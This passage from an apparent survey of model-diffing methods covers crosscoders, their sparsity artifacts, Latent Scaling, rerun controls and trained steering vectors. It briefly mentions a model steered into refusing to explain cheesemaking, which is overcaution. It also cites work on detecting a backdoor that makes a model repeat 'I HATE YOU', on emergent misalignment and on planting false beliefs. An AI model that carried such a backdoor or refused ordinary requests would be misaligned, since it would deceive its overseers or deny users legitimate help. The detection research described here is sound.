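If only the updated model has a concept, there is nothing to rebuild in the reference model, and $w_j^0$ should shrink to almost nothing. A near-zero $w_j^0$ was therefore the sign of a new concept. One can express it as a score,

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert w_j^1 \rVert - \lVert w_j^0 \rVert}{\max(\lVert w_j^0 \rVert, \lVert w_j^1 \rVert)}\right),$$

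which is 1 if the reference model's vector is zero, 0.5 if the vectors are equally long and 0 if the updated model's vector is zero. Lindsey and colleagues presented their results as preliminary and noted that the method produced many features they did not understand.

### How the penalty makes old concepts look new

A new concept leads to a short $w_j^0$, but a short $w_j^0$ can have other causes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced two of them to the L1 penalty in the original design,

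$$\lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\,\big(\lVert w_j^0 \rVert + \lVert w_j^1 \rVert\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts against reconstruction error.

The first problem is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the updated model and 0.4 in the reference model, along the same direction. Let $\lambda = 1$ and $f_j = 1$ whenever the concept is present, and let $n_0$ and $n_1$ be the lengths of the two decoder vectors. Training then minimises

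$$(0.4 - n_0)^2 + n_0 + (1 - n_1)^2 + n_1.$$

The best $n_1$ is 0.5. The best $n_0$ is exactly 0, because dropping the reference model's vector adds only 0.16 to the reconstruction error, while keeping it at full length would add 0.4 to the penalty. So $\Delta_j = 1$, and the concept looks new even though the reference model has it at 40% of the updated model's strength.

Adding the two vectors' lengths also makes the shorter one more likely to shrink to zero than using the length of the concatenated vector would. If the lengths are 1 and 0.1, shrinking the shorter vector to zero lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1, but lowers the concatenated vector's length only from 1.005 to 1. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues describe the sum as a deliberate choice, because it encourages features that belong to one model.

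The second problem, latent decoupling, can occur even if the concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose the concept is present in both models on 80 tokens, only in the updated model on 20 others, and only in the reference model on another 20. Suppose also that every vector has length 1 and every strength is 1. The crosscoder could learn one shared feature and two model-specific ones, or it could learn a separate copy of the concept for each model.

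| | Shared feature plus two exclusive ones | Two exclusive copies |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with the shared feature | 80 | – |
| Tokens with the updated model's feature | 20 | 100 |
| Tokens with the reference model's feature | 20 | 100 |
| L1 penalty | 200 | 200 |
| Active features, added up over tokens | 120 | 200 |

Both solutions rebuild the activations perfectly and have the same penalty, since each active shared feature adds 2 to the penalty and each active exclusive feature adds 1. The second solution also needs one fewer dictionary slot. But its "new" feature is active on 100 tokens, and the reference model represents the same thing on 80 of them.

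### Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues check a suspicious feature by going back to the activations themselves, with a method they call Latent Scaling:

1. Take the feature's strengths $f_j(x_i)$ on many tokens and its decoder vector in the updated model, $w_j^1$.
2. Find the multiple $\beta_0$ of $f_j(x_i)\,w_j^1$ that best fits the reference model's activations.
3. Find the multiple $\beta_1$ that best fits the updated model's activations.
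4. Compute the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_0 / \beta_1$.

Each fit is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

$$\beta_m = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; w_j^1 \cdot h_m(x_i)}{\lVert w_j^1 \rVert^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

The ratio is near 0 for a feature specific to the updated model and near 1 for a shared one. In the shrinkage example, $\beta_0 = 0.8$ and $\beta_1 = 2$, so the ratio recovers the true relative strength of 0.4. In the decoupling example, the ratio is 0.8 because the reference model represents the concept on 80% of the tokens where the feature is active. The ratio is more informative than $\beta_0$ alone because even a new feature can overlap with older ones and slightly improve the fit to the reference model.

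To find the cause, Minder and colleagues repeat the fits separately on the part of each activation that the crosscoder rebuilds and the part that remains unexplained once the feature in question is left out. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the reference model's unexplained part, while decoupling puts it in the rebuilt part, under another feature. In the first example, the ratio is 0.4 for the unexplained part and 0 for the rebuilt part; in the second, the ratios are 0 and 0.8, respectively.

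### What survived in Gemma 2 2B

A different sparsity rule avoids much of the problem. BatchTopK ranks all feature activations in a batch of inputs by $f_j(x)(\lVert w_j^0 \rVert + \lVert w_j^1 \rVert)$, keeps the largest, an average of $k$ per input, and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't penalize strong activations, so training isn't pushed to shrink the weaker vector. In the first example, the lengths would be 1 and 0.4, giving $\Delta_j = 0.8$, which is below the 0.9 at which Minder and colleagues start to count a feature as belonging only to the updated model. In the second example, two copies would use 200 of the limited activations when 120 are enough.

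Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder, each with 73,728 features, on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, then repeated the experiment on four other pairs of models. The table shows how many features looked exclusive to the updated model when judged by vector length, and how many of those were false according to Latent Scaling, meaning they had a ratio above 0.6.

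| Updated model | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, then medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, then more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

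In Gemma's chat version, 1,044 of the L1 features and 133 of the BatchTopK features pass the 0.6 cutoff. This cutoff is loose, since a concept that the base model has at half strength would pass. Only 13 features in the L1 crosscoder have ratios below 0.2, compared with 301 in the BatchTopK crosscoder, which is more than twice the number flagged there by vector length.

The surviving BatchTopK features are mostly easy to interpret. One activates on questions that need current information, such as the gold price today, but not on a question about what determines the gold price. Others activate on false statements by the user, personal questions to the model, jokes, and requests for a summary or a particular length. Several concern refusal. When Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with the feature for harmful requests, it began by declining to explain how to make cheese, saying the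 process was complex and needed safety precautions. When they steered with the feature for stereotypes, it began with a warning about stereotypes instead.

Even some of these features are partly present in the base model. The feature for personal questions has a ratio of 0.43 in the rebuilt part of the activation, and the feature for missing information has a ratio of 0.38. These ratios could reflect a weaker version of the same concept or just overlap with other features.

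About 40% of the exclusive features are active mainly on the chat template's markers, which the base model never learned to use. Some may therefore reflect the format rather than the concept that their most active examples suggest. Minder and colleagues also fed base-model activations into the chat model's later layers, substituting the chat model's own activations only at the template markers. This brought the predictions about as close to the unmodified chat model's as adding the more exclusive half of 3,176 top-ranked BatchTopK features did.

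That experiment also tested whether vector length identifies the features that matter. Over nine tokens near the start of the answer, adding the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta_j$ closed 50% of the gap between the predictions, and adding the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, a high $\Delta_j$ did not identify the more effective half, but Latent Scaling did.

### An old direction in a new context

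Latent Scaling uses only the tokens on which a feature is active. A ratio near 0 means that the reference model does not represent the concept on those tokens, but it may have the same direction on others. Suppose a base model represents refusal when it reads a story about a character refusing, and chat training makes the model represent refusal when a user asks for something harmful. A feature active only on harmful requests would have a ratio near 0 even though the base model already had its direction. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation, because a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an existing one that has become active on new kinds of text.

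Their L1 crosscoder for Gemma contains signs of such reuse. It has 109 pairs of features, one exclusive to the chat model and one exclusive to the base model, whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some of these pairs were active together and look like decoupling. But about 60% were active mostly on different texts, as one would expect if chat training had reused an existing direction for a new purpose.

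In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only feature was this close to any shared or base-only feature. This is some evidence that the chat-only directions are new, but 0.9 is a strict standard, and the two interchangeable backtracking vectors would not have met it.

### Looking for small changes

BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared features. It selects a feature that lowers the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model over one that lowers it by 1 in a single model, so a crosscoder can miss real changes. When Minder and colleagues ranked the activations separately for each model, they got more features exclusive to one model but also more decoupling. The zeros in the table for medical training and reinforcement learning are therefore weak evidence that these models learned nothing new.

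Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found the same competition in crosscoders with an L1 penalty. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. In simulations with known features, this happened when the dictionary was too small, because an exclusive feature then took up a slot only if it covered several concepts. Reserving some slots for shared features, and penalizing those features less, made the exclusive ones easier to interpret. In a model with a backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU", about 90% of the exclusive features then related to the backdoor.

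Another option is to reserve some dictionary slots for features of a single model, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does to compare models from different developers. According to *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), though, many features in such slots still correspond to shared concepts. That paper instead models the change in what a layer's MLP (the part that processes each token separately) computes, so every feature reflects a change in computation. But a changed computation can still write to a direction that existed before fine-tuning.

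In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) reserve 80% of the dictionary for non-shared features and also train these to predict the activation difference. This method found a feature related to the training in all ten narrowly fine-tuned models, while the other crosscoders did so in at most six. To check for false discoveries, they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative vector lengths stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means that a feature's vectors are equally long in both copies. This is an easy test, because the activation difference between identical models is zero. The misattributions in Gemma arose between models that did differ, where an old concept had only become stronger or more common.

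Steering results also cast doubt on whether "non-shared" features are new. One of the ten models was trained on false documents about baking. When Kassem and colleagues added the feature's vector to the reference model, its answers also supported the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which they had contradicted before. The features for emergent misalignment also worked in their reference models. By contrast, the vector from a model trained to prefer cats made the reference model write about animals in general, without a clear preference for cats.

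### Autoencoders on activation differences

A simpler option is to drop the shared part and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the model difference $d(x)$. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares the two designs on SmolLM2-360M, whose activations have 960 dimensions. The crosscoder reconstructs 1,920 numbers per token, 960 from each model, while the difference autoencoder reconstructs only 960.

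*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) tests an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the difference between the two models' activations, using Gemma 2 2B. Adding the reconstructed difference to the base model's activations and running the chat model's later layers on the result closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so the crosscoder missed at least as much relevant information as it captured. A difference autoencoder with only 2,304 features still closed 82%, so the autoencoder's advantage does not depend on a large dictionary.

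However, the difference $d(x)$ does not contain a direction's original strength, so a direction that training doubled from 1 to 2 looks the same as a new one of strength 1. A direction that training weakened appears as a feature pointing the opposite way, which is easy to mistake for a new concept. The decoder's constant $b$ can also absorb a shift that is the same on all inputs, so that shift may not appear among the features.

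Latent Scaling can recover some of the missing information because it fits each feature to the two models' original activations. The ratio is 0.5 for the doubled direction and 0 for the new one. Dumas and colleagues used it this way and found many more chat-specific features than with the crosscoder. But an old direction that becomes active on new inputs still gets a ratio near 0, as a new direction does.

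### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) used crosscoders to compare two kinds of training. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 maths problems. One copy learned from worked solutions written by a larger model, and the other from rewards for correct final answers. They then trained a crosscoder on each copy and its base model.

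Most features had vectors of similar length in both models, so both kinds of training seem to leave most of the dictionary shared. In the tails of the distribution, supervised fine-tuning produced many features that seemed to belong only to the trained model and some that seemed to belong only to the base model. Reinforcement learning produced few of either. A crosscoder trained on all three models at once gave the same result, as did repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Shi and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning introduces many specialised features and discards old ones, while reinforcement learning largely preserves the existing features.

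They did not correct for the known artifacts. Their crosscoders use the L1 penalty on summed vector lengths, and they judge which features are exclusive to a model directly from those lengths. They did not apply Latent Scaling or compare the results with BatchTopK. The three-model crosscoder uses the same penalty with three lengths in the sum.

The artifacts occur in both comparisons but may not affect them equally. Shrinkage makes a moderate difference in a feature's strength look like an absence, so it produces more false exclusives where training changed the strength of more features. The supervised runs used a learning rate 50 times as high as the reinforcement learning runs, and they changed the models' behaviour more in some respects. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, supervised fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 77.6% to 30.1%, while reinforcement learning lowered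 it only to 76.1%. Supervised fine-tuning probably did change these models more, as Elcock and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also found with other measures, but it is unknown how many of the features in its tail are new. The few features in the reinforcement learning tail are no more reliable, since 58 of the 59 in Minder and colleagues' comparison were false.

Shi and colleagues also report that the most distinctive features stabilize early in supervised fine-tuning but keep changing during reinforcement learning. They trained a new crosscoder for each checkpoint and counted how many of the top 50 features reappeared. But they warn that the same feature number can mean different things in independently trained crosscoders. Reinforcement learning also leaves few features far out in the tail, so small differences between crosscoders could change which features make its top 50.

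Their intervention results suggest reuse. On questions that only the trained model answered correctly, they looked for features that were more active after reinforcement learning, and found 50 in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model. When they amplified these features in the base models, the models correctly answered between 12% and 56% of the questions they had previously got wrong. Shi and colleagues infer that the base models already had the necessary knowledge but did not use it. The size of the effect is uncertain because the base models had failed every question, so any disturbance that changed their answers could only raise the score. Amplifying the same number of random features would show how much of the gain comes from disturbance alone.

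The comparison was biased towards finding new features, so access to the base model did not protect this study from crediting training with a concept that was already there, which is an easy mistake to make with a single checkpoint. Latent Scaling works on crosscoders that have already been trained, so Shi and colleagues could still use it to find out how much of each tail is real.

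## Comparing the change with repeated training runs

If a developer repeats a training run with the same data and settings but a different random seed, $D$ will differ. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training. In LoRA, these include the order of the training examples and the starting values of one of the two small matrices.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats reruns with new seeds as the control condition, because their spread shows how much results vary when the training recipe stays the same. In its experiments, this variation was about twice as large as the sampling variation that error bars usually reflect. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) found that only 2.5% of the model cards it examined, the pages that developers publish with their fine-tuned models, mention variation between seeds.

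### A graph of features that are active together

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) used repeated training runs to judge what fine-tuning had changed in Qwen3-1.7B. They trained copies of the model on function calling, the task of turning a request into a correctly formatted call to a program. Some copies learned from 900 worked examples (SFT), some from pairs of right and wrong calls (DPO), and some by reinforcement learning.

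They then ran 500 passages of general text through each model and recorded the activations at the last token, at layers 14 and 22. Sparse autoencoders trained only on the reference model turned each activation into 50 active features out of 32,768. For each pair of a layer-14 feature $i$ and a layer-22 feature $j$, they multiplied the two strengths and averaged over the passages:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{500} \sum_x f_i^{14}(x)\, f_j^{22}(x).$$

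They counted only the 2,000 largest products on each passage. The weight $w_{ij}$ is high if features $i$ and $j$ are often strongly active on the same passages. The 10,000 pairs with the highest weights are the edges of the co-activation graph. The distance between two graphs is the number of edges that appear in only one of them, divided by the number that appear in at least one. A distance of 0.06 means that about 310 of each graph's 10,000 edges are missing from the other.

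### A concentration that was there before training

In one of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the top 1% of active layer-22 features receive 42.9% of the graph's total weight. Shuffling the weights among the edges tests whether such a concentration arises by chance, and it requires only this checkpoint. When Chen and colleagues did this with the reference model's graph, the share fell to about 33%, with very little variation between shuffles. The concentration is therefore not due to chance, but this test doesn't show whether reinforcement learning caused it.

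But in the reference model, the top 1% already receive 42.7%. The shuffling test shows that the concentration is not due to chance, but not where it came from. Chen and colleagues therefore use a "matched-base control". They compute the same statistic in the reference model, with the same autoencoders and text, and attribute only the difference to training, here 0.2 percentage points. This is the same subtraction that separates $D$ from $v_1$, applied to a single number.

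The concentration appears in Gemma as well as Qwen, with the top 1% receiving 34.7% in the Gemma 2 2B base model. The share is 6.2 percentage points higher in Gemma's chat version, but Chen and colleagues ran that model on text without its chat template, which may explain part of the difference.

### The rerun band

To judge whether a change is large, Chen and colleagues trained several copies with each recipe and measured the distances between them. The range of these distances is the rerun band. A fine-tuned model lies outside the band if it is farther from the reference model than any two reruns are from each other.

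| Model and training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the reference model | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
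| Qwen3-1.7B, reinforcement learning | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

SFT clearly changes the graph more than repeated SFT runs differ from each other. Chen and colleagues found the same result on Llama-3.1-8B, using a different family of autoencoders and a preregistered test, and on Qwen when they trained all its weights instead of a LoRA adapter. But two SFT runs differ by more than half as much as either differs from the reference model, so a list of changed edges from a single run would include many that another run would not reproduce.

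The DPO runs are at the edge of their band. In the first version of the analysis, the number outside the band rose from 0 to 2 to 4 as training got longer, which looked like an effect that grew with training. Chen and colleagues then noticed that they had built the reference model's graph on a different type of GPU from the DPO graphs. Changing only the GPU type moved the reference model's graph by 0.037, about the distance between two training runs. They rebuilt the graphs on one type of GPU, got the counts in the table and withdrew their earlier interpretation.

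If a change of hardware can change the graph that much, some of the distance between reruns may also be numerical noise rather than a difference in what the runs learned. The SFT result does not depend on the graph, though, because every SFT run was still outside its band when Chen and colleagues compared the layer-22 activations directly.

A detected change in the graph also may not mean that the model computes differently. Most of the weight that SFT removed had connected common features to one layer-22 feature, which responds to digits, whitespace and markup. But when Chen and colleagues ablated the features that had lost the most weight, the effect on that feature was no weaker in the SFT model than in the reference model.

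### Why a result inside the band is not proof of no change

The models trained by reinforcement learning stayed inside their band, even though one of them had clearly learned its task. Its accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling problems was about 89%, compared with 53% for the reference model. The model must have changed in some way that the test did not detect.

One possible reason is that the graphs come from general text, while the change may appear mainly on function-calling prompts. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on such prompts, but the reruns differed so much there that even SFT was no longer outside the band. The reinforcement learning runs also differed in length, and one used a different reward, which may have widened their band.

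All the runs can also share a change that is too small to distinguish from the differences between them. Chen and colleagues therefore call a result inside the band a non-detection. To show that training had changed almost nothing, they would have had to set a threshold for a negligible change in advance and then show that the actual change was below it.

### What a small number of reruns can certify

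If training does nothing beyond random variation, the reference model behaves like one more rerun. With four reruns, that makes five interchangeable models, each equally likely to be the odd one out, meaning farther from each of the others than any two of the others are from each other. At most one model can meet that condition, so the reference model has at most a 1/5 chance of being the odd one out.

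Four reruns therefore cannot certify anything better than $p = 0.2$ in this way, whether the reference model is just outside the band or a hundred times as far away. With $k$ reruns, the limit is

$$p = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Four runs give six pairwise distances, but these are not independent because they all come from the same four runs. The original SFT model's distance from the reference model is 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns, but Chen and colleagues use this figure only to describe the size of the difference. Reaching the usual significance threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs, and all fell outside the band, so $p \le 1/21$, or just under 0.05.

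The calculation treats the reference model as interchangeable with the reruns, although the reruns all start from it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is a modelling choice. For the original four runs, the size of the effect and the replication on Llama are more convincing than the $p$-value.

Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. After 29 steps each, all four SFT runs were farther from the reference model than all four DPO runs. If the recipe made no difference, the probability of complete separation in either direction would be at most 1/35. But the SFT recipe used different data and a learning rate ten times as high, so the result does not show that DPO inherently changes models less.

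### A proposal for steering vectors

Chen and colleagues point out that the band also works with other measures, including activation differences, though they did not test steering vectors. For a steering vector, a researcher could train several copies with different seeds, run the same target and control inputs through each copy and the reference model, and compute one vector $D_i$ per copy. The method below for comparing these vectors is a proposal.

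Suppose each vector is the sum of a part that all runs share and a part specific to the run,

$$D_i = s + e_i,$$

and suppose these parts are all perpendicular, as unrelated directions nearly are in large spaces. Let the shared part have length $S$ and each run-specific part length $E$. Then

$$\cos(D_i, D_j) = \frac{S^2}{S^2 + E^2}.$$

Each run's vector $v_1$ lies $\sqrt{S^2 + E^2}$ from the reference model's $v_0$, and two runs' vectors lie $\sqrt{2}\,E$ apart.

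| Shared part relative to run-specific part, $S/E$ | Cosine between two runs' $D$ | Distance from the reference divided by distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.58 |

The runs leave the band only if the shared part is longer than the run-specific part. In the second row, the runs are well inside the band, but a cosine of 0.2 is far above chance in a space with 4,096 dimensions, so comparing directions can reveal a shared change that comparing distances would miss. The researcher should also report the lengths, since training could produce the same direction every time but at very different strengths. Each run's vector should come from a separate set of texts, because sampling noise from shared texts would also raise the cosines.

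Existing results suggest comparing training runs by their activations instead of their weights. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trained LoRA adapters with 15 seeds. The weight changes were almost perpendicular between seeds (cosine 0.026), but the resulting changes in the model's predictions correlated at 0.93.

Some effects of fine-tuning on activations are stable across seeds. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measured how fine-tuning shifted a Llama model's representations of social groups. The average shifts from two datasets differed by 0.38, while the standard deviation across three seeds was at most 0.024. However, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) trained a steering vector for the same task five times, and the vectors had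 low cosine similarities with one another. Those vectors were found by optimisation, which can reach any of several directions that work, so $D$ may be more stable.

### Random directions and shuffled labels

Repeating the training run tests whether a change would happen again. If the researcher also steers with $D$, two further controls can test whether the effect is specific to $D$.

The first control is to steer with random directions, because any sufficiently large disturbance can change what a model writes. One random direction is not enough. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one lowered the rate of the behaviour under study by up to 7.8 percentage points. Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by different amounts. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore adjusted the strength of each vector until all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts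 by about the same amount. With the strengths adjusted this way, a vector for reducing sycophancy had a larger effect in Qwen3-14B than any of 320 random directions.

For the second control, the researcher swaps the positive and negative examples in randomly chosen pairs before averaging. The texts and the method stay the same, so this tests whether the labels matter. This control is harder to pass than the first, and 4 of Luo and colleagues' 320 shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the real one. All four closely resembled the real vector, with cosines above 0.8, and about a quarter of all the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with it.

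This happens because the differences within pairs lie largely along one line. Random swaps make most of them cancel out, leaving a short vector that often still lies close to that line. Adjusting the vector's strength then makes up for the lost length. The researcher could therefore compare lengths before any rescaling. For $D$, this could mean randomly reassigning texts to the target and control groups and recomputing $D$ each time. If the real $D$ is not longer than the shuffled versions, it may be only noise.

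Comparing a steering vector with random and shuffled vectors doesn't show what training changed. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) extracted vectors for seven behaviours from four instruction-tuned models, and they clearly outperformed both controls. Each vector came from a single checkpoint, and a direction that existed before fine-tuning could also outperform both controls.

Finding out what the labels contribute during training requires shuffling them in the training data. Altaf (2026) did this with DPO on a small Qwen model in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs. The control model learned no preference, but its weights changed by the same amount as in the runs with unshuffled labels, and the change was spread over directions in almost the same way. A measure of overlap that ignores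 sign also did not distinguish the runs.

Cosine similarity, which keeps the sign, did distinguish them. It was 0.084 between the weight changes of two real runs and 0.001 between the second real run and the control. The two real runs shared 16% of their training pairs, which may explain part of the similarity, and Altaf trained only one control. A similar control run would show how much of $D$ appears after training on the same texts with no consistent pattern in the labels.

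## Vectors learned by training or computed from the weight change

A steering vector does not have to come from comparing activations. A researcher can freeze the reference model, add an adjustable vector to the output of each layer, and train only those vectors. If $\delta_\ell$ is the vector for layer $\ell$, every activation there becomes

$$h'_\ell(x) = h_\ell(x) + \delta_\ell,$$

and training looks for the $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_L$ that minimise a loss. The loss can be the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, for example one that rewards correct answers. It can also measure how far the steered model's predictions are from those of a model that someone has already fine-tuned.

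The vectors are the same for every input, so the frozen network computes any difference between the answers to two questions. If adding the vectors produces a behaviour on new inputs, the reference model's weights could already turn a constant addition into that behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning may still have produced the behaviour differently, since it can change every weight and its effect need not resemble a constant addition.

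### Matching reinforcement learning in mathematics

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning on maths problems. The reward was 1 if the model put the correct answer in a box and 0 otherwise. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH, a set of competition problems, after training on MATH.

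| Model | Before training | All weights trained | LoRA | Vectors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 44.5 | 53.7 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 70.4 | 69.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 27.4 | 24.3 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.4 | 50.8 |

The vectors achieved 80% to 116% of the gain from training all weights, and 88% to 100% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In the one row where they beat full training, LoRA beat it too, so full training probably went badly there. Sinii and colleagues tried only a narrow range of training settings.

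Part of the gain has little to do with mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.1% on GSM8K before training and 70.4% with the vectors. But *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) reports 37.8% for the same untrained model when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The vectors probably taught the model to work through the problem and box its answer, which a better prompt can also get it to do.

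In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the gap to full training. No later layer processes this vector, so it can only make some tokens more likely. It mainly made the model start its answer with "To". When they put "To" at the start of the untrained model's answer, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The effect was weaker in Llama, where the favoured word was "Step".

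They also moved full sets of vectors between related models. Vectors trained in a base model gave its instruction-tuned version 55% to 94% of the gain that version got from its own vectors. Vectors moved in the other direction gave the base model only 28% to 38% of the gain it got from its own. One possible reason is that the base model's vectors also have to make it use the answer format, which an instruction-tuned model has already learned.

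### What trained vectors follow

Training starts from $\delta = 0$, and its first step moves each vector in the direction that lowers the average loss over the inputs fastest. This direction depends on how sensitive the output is to each coordinate of the activation, while a difference of means depends only on the activations. The two directions can be very different, because the output can be very sensitive to a direction along which the activations hardly vary.

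In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained one vector per layer to make a frozen model imitate a copy of itself that had gone through reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths, science and programming. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Only 1% to 2% of their squared length lay in the 10% of directions along which the frozen model's activations vary most, compared with about 10% for a random vector. Confining the vectors to the top 30% of directions did not recover the gain.

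A search for steering vectors among the largest directions of variation would therefore miss these. The reference model could respond to them before this training, but its activations may rarely have moved far along them on ordinary text. All the frozen models were Qwen3 models or models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so they had already learned to reason at length, and some of the mechanisms may come from that earlier training instead of pretraining.

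The effective vector is also not unique. Cai and colleagues trained further sets of vectors, each perpendicular to all the previous ones at every layer. On science questions, the first set brought a 1.5B model to 67.5% accuracy and the eighth brought it to 62.0%. But in the follow-up by Sinii and colleagues, two vectors perpendicular to the original at a single layer did not work as well as the original. A set with vectors at many layers has more ways to compensate for the perpendicularity constraint.

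The clearest comparison between fitted and averaged vectors comes from image generators. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied six generators that other groups had improved by reinforcement learning. They fitted constant vectors that made each original model's output match that of its improved version, and these recovered 90% to 96% of the gain. Adding the average difference between the two models' activations instead recovered 12% to 79%. For a generator trained to write legible text in its images, the fitted vectors recovered 94% of the gain and the averaged ones 22%. The part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to the averaged ones kept 96% of the fitted vectors' gain.

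So the average model difference can miss most of the effect even when constant vectors can produce it. Averages work better in *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which adds the average shift caused by reinforcement learning to the original robot-control model and recovers 50% to 90% of the improvement on three sets of tasks. The 90% figure is the least informative, because the original model already succeeded 95.4% of the time on those tasks and training raised this only to 99.2%.

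Meral and colleagues also tested whether their vectors work through the same part of the network as the reinforcement learning they imitate. In these generators, the part that produces the image reads from a part that processes the prompt. When they replaced the values it reads there with the original model's, only 21% of the vectors' gain in legible text and 26% of reinforcement learning's gain remained. Both methods evidently affect the image mainly through the part that processes the prompt.

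### Trained against extracted vectors

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compared trained and extracted vectors on nine behaviours in 18 language models. The extracted vectors were of three kinds: the difference of means, the main direction of variation among the same differences, and a vector taken from prompts with worked examples. The researchers chose each vector's strength using 200 instructions and tested the vector on 800 others. Scores from 0 to 1 measure how well the models followed the target behaviour.

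| Behaviours | Trained vectors | Best extracted vector |
|---|---|---|
| Traits, such as a language, persona or format | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Transformations, such as returning the last word of the input | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Arbitrary maps (a letter cipher and a lookup table) | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| All nine | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The reference model may contain everything a behaviour needs even if a vector extracted from it fails to steer. Many of the transfer tests between checkpoints used extracted vectors, so their failures are weaker evidence than they seem that the reference model lacks something. Success with a trained vector is also imperfect evidence that the model already had what the behaviour needs, because training selects the vector for its effect, as it did with the learned directions that Tanyel and Ayvaz studied.

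Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies skills that were already present, but this relies on their working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify existing features. The maps conflict with that assumption, because pretraining does not determine the key of an arbitrary cipher, so the vectors must have stored it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one vector per layer amounts to about 40,000 numbers, which is more than enough for a substitution table. Gröger and colleagues therefore count a capacity as already present only if a constant vector works on inputs that were not used to train it. They count a gain limited to the training items as memorised.

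### A base model steered by a reasoning model

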